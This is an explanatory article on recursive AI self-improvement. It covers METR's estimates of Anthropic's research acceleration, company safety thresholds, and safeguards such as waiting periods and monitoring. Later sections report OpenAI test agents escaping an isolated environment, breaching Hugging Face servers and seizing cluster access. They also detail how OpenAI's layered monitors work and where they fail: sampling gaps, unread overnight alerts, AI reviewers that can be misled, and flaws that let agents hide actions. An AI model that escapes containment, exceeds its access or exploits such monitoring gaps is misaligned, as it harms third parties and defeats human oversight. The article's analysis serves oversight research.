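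The loop could also produce a spurt of growth and then stall. If a program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. But the METR researchers don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

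### Can AI agents answer open research questions?

AI does best at research when a computer can score each attempt, as when the goal is to make a program run faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on questions with no such score. They chose two then-unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so an AI agent couldn't find the answers online or recall them from its training. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle.

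The papers' authors wrote a research question for each agent without hinting at promising approaches. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for running the model, rented processors for experiments and full internet access. During the runs, the organisers fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked the agents to make their papers more readable. The authors graded the results as they would conference submissions.

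The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected errors to stop them. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it. Both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

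Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two failures in two attempts are still a tiny sample, compatible with a success rate of up to 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, though the low scores suggest that the agents weren't close to succeeding. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred approaches like their own. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

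A low success rate would matter less if AI could make thousands of attempts and pick out the good ones. The agents' own reviewing tool rejected every draft, but all the drafts were poor, so this doesn't show whether the tool can tell good drafts from bad or would reject any draft. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions. The study is good evidence against a self-improvement loop without human direction in mid-2026, and weaker evidence against one in which people choose the questions and AI does most of the work.

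### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument for late recognition in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three quarters of people who were alone reported it, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of fire than as a signal that makes it socially acceptable to leave. He predicted that no such signal would come before AI matched people's general abilities, and that experts would still disagree shortly before AI reached that point.

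The same argument applied to self-improvement is that people hand research over to AI gradually, measurements are too rough to reveal an acceleration, only later events can show whether it will last, and nobody will act without an agreed signal.

The gradual handover is well documented. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their own files, and AI agents later wrote and edited whole files. If the loop started this gradually, any start date would be partly a convention, like the start date of a drought.

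A modest acceleration is also hard to measure, and even the choice of scale matters. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The index used earlier to illustrate monitoring normally rises 2.5 points every two months, and detecting a doubled pace took 13 months on average. A tenfold increase in pace would be easier to detect, because the next reading would show a rise of about 25 points, far outside the normal variation. But by then AI would have made 20 months of ordinary progress in two, so quick detection might still leave little time to respond.

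Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about how returns will change later, even good measurements over a limited period can't show whether an acceleration is a self-sustaining explosion or only a spurt. Similarly, the first months of data can't confirm a recession. People can act before settling this. If research suddenly goes ten times as fast, that is a good reason to stop and investigate, even if the acceleration would have faded by itself.

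The claim that nobody will act is the weakest, because people can agree on a signal in advance. An obvious candidate is a successor that an AI builds without human direction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 a 60% chance that an AI capable of building its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Staff would know whether anyone had directed the work, and computer records could confirm it. Outsiders would still depend on the company to tell them, and they would need to agree on how much human involvement counts as direction.

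People may recognise the hazard of self-improving AI late, mainly because they may not be able to tell a lasting acceleration in progress from a temporary one in time. Measurements of progress are noisy, and people would have to wait to see whether the acceleration continued. They could recognise when an AI had built its successor without human help, but that might happen after a dangerous acceleration or without one. A long delay before harm appears is less likely to be the main problem, since faster progress should show up within months. The exception is a flaw that an AI passes on to its successors, which could stay hidden until one of them was powerful enough to do serious damage.

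### When rivals can't tell who has started

Late recognition also makes it harder for rivals to hold back together. Conitzer models two companies or countries that each decide whether to start a self-improvement loop. A player who starts one gains 1, and each loop does expected damage r to both players. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r.

A self-interested player starts a loop if r is below 1, whatever the other does. But if r is above one half, both are better off when neither starts, so between one half and 1 they face a prisoner's dilemma. With r at three quarters, for example, both start and each loses half a unit, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back. If r is above 1, starting a loop harms even the player who starts it, so neither has a reason to.

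The result changes if the risks don't add up. Perhaps self-improvement would always end in disaster, or never would, and nobody knows which. A second loop then adds no danger once the first has started. With r at 1.5, a player gets:

| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player holds back | −1.5 | 0 |

Here each player does best by copying the other. Conitzer compares them to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one does, the other gains nothing by refraining. Conitzer suggests that AI companies could drift into the worse outcome because they are used to everyone pushing ahead. The model leaves out a great deal. Conitzer doesn't claim to know r, and argues that people still understand the risks poorly.

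In practice, a player may not know whether the rival has started. If r is 1.5, starting always has a payoff of −0.5, and holding back has an expected payoff of −1.5 times the probability that the rival has started. A player would therefore start once that probability passed one third. For any r above 1, the cut-off is 1 − 1/r, so a player who puts the damage at 10 would hold back until it was 90% sure that the rival had started.

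Conitzer notes that a clearly defined red line could make starting self-improvement a distinct decision. If rivals could also check that nobody had crossed it, they would have less reason to start a self-improvement loop out of suspicion.

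## What happened when AI companies set thresholds for self-improvement?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI-driven research in their safety policies. A company that reaches one of its thresholds should take further steps, such as protecting its models better against theft. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each concluded that it had reached one of its thresholds. More is publicly known about Anthropic's case because the company let METR examine its internal data.

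### What each company measures

The companies call these levels thresholds, but they work as limits, because people chose them as points at which to act and nobody has shown that danger begins there.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, contains a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or its progress could double in pace, so that one year brings what would take two at the baseline rate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that follows the company's filings, sets out the conditions for a doubling:

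- Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Under Anthropic's policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. The policy also distinguishes between faster progress and higher researcher productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for their experiments.

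Anthropic's 2024 policy used a different measure, the growth of "effective" computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently a company uses it. The threshold would be met if effective computing power grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

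OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise from either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than people. The lagging indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

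The lagging indicator would come very late. If a generation takes 4 weeks instead of 20, and OpenAI waits three months to confirm the speed-up, it will have built three new generations by then. Those three months of progress would have taken 65 weeks at the 2024 pace.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two levels. One applies when people have used AI to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This wording includes no number, and Google can recognise the level only after the acceleration has happened, because it refers to what AI has already done. The other applies when AI could do the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at about the same cost.

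| Threshold | What the company looks for | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | AI helps to double the pace of progress, or could replace all researchers | Planned improvements in security, monitoring and testing |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher like a skilled engineer | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research runs without people, or generations arrive five times as fast | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
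| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster | Stronger security and a review of the case that the model is safe |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any AI research team | Stricter security still, and the same kind of review |

Each company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. At Google, internal councils review the evidence. Anthropic invites outside reviewers to comment on its risk reports, but those reviewers can't decide whether it has reached a threshold.

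### When tests and surveys stopped being informative

The simplest way to show that a model is far below a threshold is to give it research tasks that it fails, but by the end of 2025 this was becoming difficult. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported that the model scored close to the maximum on all the company's tests of AI research. A much better model would get almost the same scores. A discussion that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the model's results and concluded that the card contained very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

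Anthropic turned to other evidence. In February 2026 it published a risk report in which it argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied heavily on material the public couldn't see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model.

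METR wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few participants, and its wording and answer options were poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, the argument dealt with full automation and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That evidence supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but a company can't use it to decide whether to release the next model.

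METR had reason to distrust surveys. In its early 2025 experiment, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools were making them faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that returning developers needed 18% less time with AI, which is about 1.2 times as fast, with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits needed only 4% less time. Both estimates probably understate the benefit, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that gained most from AI.

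Participants in a survey that METR published in May 2026 gave much higher figures. They typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, since people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold gain in the April survey, and that by October users of the best internal model estimated a gain of around twelvefold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the October figure as very weak evidence because staff had answered casual Slack polls with little effort. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's overall pace could have increased by much less.

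A survey of this kind can suggest that AI is helping more than it did last year, but not whether the company's pace is 1.7 or 2.2 times the baseline, a judgement that Anthropic's policy requires people to make.

### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

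Anthropic's private version was less definite than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

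METR's point is strong. Nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so an acceleration of 1.97 is practically the same as 2. "Less than 2" covers both 1.97 and 1.1, but 1.1 would be far below the company's threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

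In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card that reported no sustained doubling in speed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate doesn't rule out a doubling. METR had been working inside Anthropic for more than a month when the model was released.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the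 work.

The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress on the index as in the previous two.

Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, affected the result. They were better than any model the public had seen. The system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 without the newest data. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. Outsiders would therefore have detected the acceleration later than Anthropic's staff, even with the same statistical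 method.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

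The estimate of 1.4 matters because the index is supposed to put all models on one scale. METR offers two explanations for why adding other companies' models lowers the figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic started from a higher level and has accelerated less than the main estimate implies.

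Any estimate of the speed-up depends as much on the pace before October 2025 as on the pace since. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR used, recent progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast as normal. To guard against a slow baseline, Anthropic's policy also compares the pace with the company's fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. But staff now use AI throughout their work, so nobody can observe how fast they would progress without it, and the comparison depends more on guesswork each year.

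The index also consists of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. METR accepts that AI performance on messier work may not have improved as much, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents ran hundreds of experiments but made poor decisions about what to pursue, which is some evidence for this. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

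METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The uncertainty in a trend is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power of 1.5. Reducing the statistical margin from about 0.65 on either side to 0.1 would therefore take around three and a half years of data like the last year's, even if the pace stayed constant and METR knew the earlier trend exactly. A company whose policy depends on whether the pace is above or below 2 would have to make a decision long before there was enough data to settle the question.

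### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A doubling counts under Anthropic's policy only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026.

METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that Anthropic had not increased its training compute any faster than before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but in METR's view couldn't explain why it had lasted. Staff also reported using AI far more. They told METR that it helped mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

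Ruling out other causes is a weak method when people know only some of the possible ones. A new idea has sped up progress before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Researchers developed that technique without handing their work over to AI. A similar advance inside Anthropic could have raised the pace for a year. METR itself thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and it calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

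Whether Anthropic reached its threshold depends partly on how much of the speedup AI caused. If the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, other factors caused the remaining 0.18, so the pace without AI would have been 1.18. The current pace is about 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18). By METR's central figures, then, the pace had not doubled relative to what Anthropic would achieve today without AI, though it had nearly doubled relative to Anthropic's past record. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

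Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. The conclusions did depend on the missing material, which includes most of the grounds for the 80% estimate and the forecasts for future models. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

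Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

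This is a reasonable defence for withholding a technique, but a weaker one for withholding numbers such as the company's forecast of how much its next model will speed up research. McCandlish acknowledged that those numbers are also commercially valuable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A government body could examine the full report without passing it to competitors.

### Anthropic declares that it has met the threshold

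In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October before it sold its shares, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". According to Zinner, Anthropic amended this passage on 2 November to add that this had already happened. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic also warned that it might "imminently meet" its threshold.

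In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company said it was not relying on what it had observed from its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the page about its policy.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain, and the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

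The two judgements are compatible because the card assesses one model, while the prospectus assesses how fast the whole company is moving. But they show why it is difficult to attach this kind of threshold to a product. A company usually examines risks when it releases a model, and each model may look only a little better than the last. The pace of improvement depends on how soon the next one follows, which no test of a single model can measure.

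Whether Anthropic's determination was early or late depends on whether its models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR found plausible. If they had, the company took almost four months to declare it. At 1.9 times the old pace, it would have made more than seven months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. If they hadn't, Anthropic made the determination before the threshold was crossed, as its policy allows.

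### Should a company act on a forecast?

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that much of the evidence about acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". Test scores measure the result of research that people and AI systems have already done. A company that waited for the scores to confirm a doubling would start to strengthen its security only after the faster research was well under way. On this view, a good limit should produce a determination based on expected models.

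The calculation that engineers use for a trip point supports this. Suppose the pace of research, compared with the baseline, rises by 0.1 a month. Faster research takes three months to show up in test scores, and better security takes another three months to install. To be ready when the pace doubles, the company must act when its scores show

2 − (0.1 × 6) = 1.4

By that standard, a company that waited until it measured 1.9 would act late, so it would have to rely on forecasts. The numbers are invented, and harm doesn't necessarily begin when the pace doubles. But the calculation shows why "less than a factor of 2" was little reassurance in August, when Anthropic's own estimate was just below 2.

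Other people can see the formula and the reading behind an engineer's trip point, so they can tell whether the shutdown should have happened. They can't check Anthropic's determination in this way, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. A less careful company with the same freedom to rely on private expectations could decide that it expected no doubling. Publishing the forecast rule in advance would partly fix this. For example, a company could commit to making the determination whenever its central forecast for the next six months exceeded a stated pace. It could then show the forecasts to an outside reviewer, even if it kept them from the public.

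McCandlish is also the executive responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. In its prospectus five days later, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implied.

### OpenAI rates a model as High

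On 17 November, a week after Anthropic's determination, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. The two announcements describe different achievements, because OpenAI was judging how useful one model is to its researchers, while Anthropic was judging how quickly its research is advancing.

An AI company could be at High under OpenAI's framework and still be below the threshold in Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace of progress, even if everyone agreed on the facts. High corresponds to an extra engineer for every researcher, which would at most roughly double the research effort. In the economic model of feedback, with a return to effort of 0.6, doubling effort would make progress about 52% faster. The gain could be even smaller if experiments were the bottleneck.

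The High threshold can also give early warning, because OpenAI can judge a model's usefulness before the research it assists has produced anything, without waiting for a trend in test scores. But OpenAI has to compare the model with an imagined assistant and with researchers as they worked in 2024. Tests of coding and research tasks can inform that comparison but can't settle it, because good results on short tasks may not carry over to weeks of work. Staff surveys could provide the missing evidence, but METR's experiments suggest that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

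OpenAI's framework leaves a very wide gap between its High and Critical thresholds. At High, AI assists researchers, while at Critical it can do all the research or has made progress five times as fast for months. OpenAI could double or triple its pace without meeting either condition for Critical, and the framework would prescribe no new response before then.

### What the declarations required

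Anthropic's earlier policies required safeguards for each level of capability and, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing development if those safeguards weren't ready. The version that replaced them in February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says there that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Meeting the threshold in November therefore led to further security, monitoring and reporting, but did not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

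On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, along with other restrictions on research. The threshold may not have caused the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the determination. The post also objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule.

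One advantage of weak consequences is that a company loses little by admitting it has met a threshold, so it has less reason to interpret the evidence in its own favour. If Anthropic had still been bound to pause, the difference between 1.97 and 2 might have been worth billions of dollars to the company, and its own employees would have been measuring it. OpenAI may face that problem at Critical, where its framework calls for a halt. If consequences are stronger, someone other than the company needs to decide when they apply.

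## What protects people if the onset of AI self-improvement is missed?

A threshold protects people only if the company notices in time that its models have crossed it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the models might already have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's rules called for a pause. A company could miss the start of self-improvement in the same way, and would then depend on safeguards already in place.

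### Rules about how AI takes part in research

A company can limit AI's role in its research, however capable the AI is. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a project on self-improving AI because there are no agreed signals for when to watch such systems more closely. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which set-ups need stronger safeguards.

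Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe three properties that could help to answer this. They ask how long a change lasts, what the AI is able to change, and how much of the process runs without people. These examples show how set-ups can differ:

| Set-up | How long changes last | What the AI can change | Who accepts the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
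| A chatbot corrects its own answer | One conversation | The answer | The user |
| A coding agent saves methods for later use | Many tasks | Its notes and tools | Usually the agent |
| A research system trains its successor and revises the tests that judge it | All later models | The model, the tests and the training method | The system |

A rule could require strict safeguards for the third set-up regardless of the model's test scores. The company would know when the rule applied because it would have built the set-up itself, whereas METR had to estimate Anthropic's pace of progress from noisy data. But a company can also drift into the third set-up by handing over tasks one at a time.

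Requiring human approval is meant to prevent AI self-improvement from starting unnoticed. In 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Keeping that approval meaningful is difficult, especially as research speeds up. If AI agents submit 1,000 research decisions a day and each takes ten minutes to check, a company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them. If research becomes ten times as fast, the company needs about 210 people, or the original 21 have only one minute for each decision.

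People have to save their attention for the few decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as starting a large training run or giving agents more access. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* recommends naming a person responsible for each system, as financial regulators do for automated systems, and supervising more independent AI more closely. Naming someone makes clear who must answer for a mistake, but it doesn't help that person understand the AI's work.

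A waiting period is easier to enforce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports. If each model has to wait before it helps to build the next, then even if all other steps were instant, a company could complete at most

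- 26 rounds a year with a 14-day wait
- 6 rounds a year with a 60-day wait
- 4 rounds a year with a 90-day wait

This limit would hold even if nobody noticed that a self-improvement loop had started. But it wouldn't cap how much each model improved on the last, and older models could keep doing research during the wait.

The wait also gives people time to find faults. Suppose a serious fault takes 30 days to find on average (an invented figure), with the same chance of being found each day. A 14-day wait would be long enough to find it in 37% of cases, a 60-day wait in 86%, and a 90-day wait in 95%. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and has said that Anthropic may lengthen it. Under the 30-day assumption, though, a 14-day wait would let most serious faults pass to the next model before anyone knew about them.

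### How OpenAI monitors its agents

The agents in the July incident were taking a test of their hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped, coordinated with each other and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI also had no monitors for misaligned behaviour on these tests. According to The National Law Review, OpenAI learned of the attack only after one of the targets had begun to track it.

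OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI describes four layers, which use more computing power as a case becomes more serious:

1. Small programs look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer.
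2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An AI investigator reads the agent's full history and can run code to work out what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated check compares the agent's record with other data, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random sample guards against kinds of misbehaviour that the first layer can't recognise. If an agent misbehaves in 14 separate pieces of activity, the sample has a 51% chance of including at least one of them. With 59 pieces, the chance is 95%. A single harmful act has only a 5% chance of reaching the second layer this way.

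The second and third layers both rely on AI models to interpret an agent's behaviour, so an agent that could mislead one might mislead the other. OpenAI doesn't penalise a model in training when the monitors catch it misbehaving, because its earlier research found that the model may then learn to keep signs of misconduct out of its written reasoning. OpenAI believes its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what that reasoning reveals.

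Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing at about 20% for OpenAI's most capable training runs.

### What the replay of the July incident shows

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded activity with the monitors switched on. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

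If the breach counts as the point of no return, people had at least 30.5 hours for detection and response together. CPO Magazine describes OpenAI's plan for responding, under which an investigator has 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and otherwise the process must be shut down. Detection and response would then take about an hour:

0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour, against 30.5 hours available

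This margin looks very large, but it depends on somebody seeing the alert. Diario TI reports that false alarms are too common for OpenAI to send urgent alerts around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Others wait for working hours, and OpenAI has switched these alerts off for employees' use of its coding tool, Codex. If an alert came at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the response would take at least 63 hours, twice the time available. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes, which would remove most of this problem.

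The available time also depends on the harm. An agent that only needed to send one stolen file might finish within minutes of escaping, before the first alert.

The replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI improved them after learning what the agents had done. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being watched, whereas live agents might change their behaviour. And one success in one attempt doesn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a system that catches only 5% of incidents. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates from its other tests, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

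A real incident in September is better evidence. An OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI can only count the incidents it knows about, so the incident can't show how many others it missed.

Even perfect monitoring of this kind could miss the start of self-improvement. OpenAI's monitors look for agents that deceive people or exceed their authority. Agents that made research ten times as fast while following every rule would not set them off. The monitors would help later, if self-improvement produced a model that broke the rules and people could still stop it.

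### Outside assessors inside the companies

Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. Diario TI adds that about 10% of the Codex activity OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

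METR and Redwood examined the system as it was up to 21 July, before OpenAI had finished expanding it. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details.

On 16 November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have a team of six there for four months. Apollo will assess four claims:

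- Training didn't reward models for working covertly against their developers.
- Strong tests don't provoke models into doing so.
- Models haven't tried to do so during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

OpenAI intends this work to complement its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms submit safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

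The claims that Apollo will assess depend on each other. If monitors can't detect covert behaviour, finding none is little evidence that there is none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would work against its developers. If monitoring would expose 90% of such models, finding no covert behaviour lowers that chance to about 1%. If monitoring would expose only half of them, finding none lowers it only to about 5%.

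Requiring a company to produce a new safety case before it continued training could protect people after a missed onset. Training would stop by default if the company couldn't argue that continuing was safe, whether or not anyone had noticed an acceleration. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei wants laws that would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and let governments block unsafe ones. OpenAI and Anthropic currently decide for themselves whether their safety arguments are good enough.

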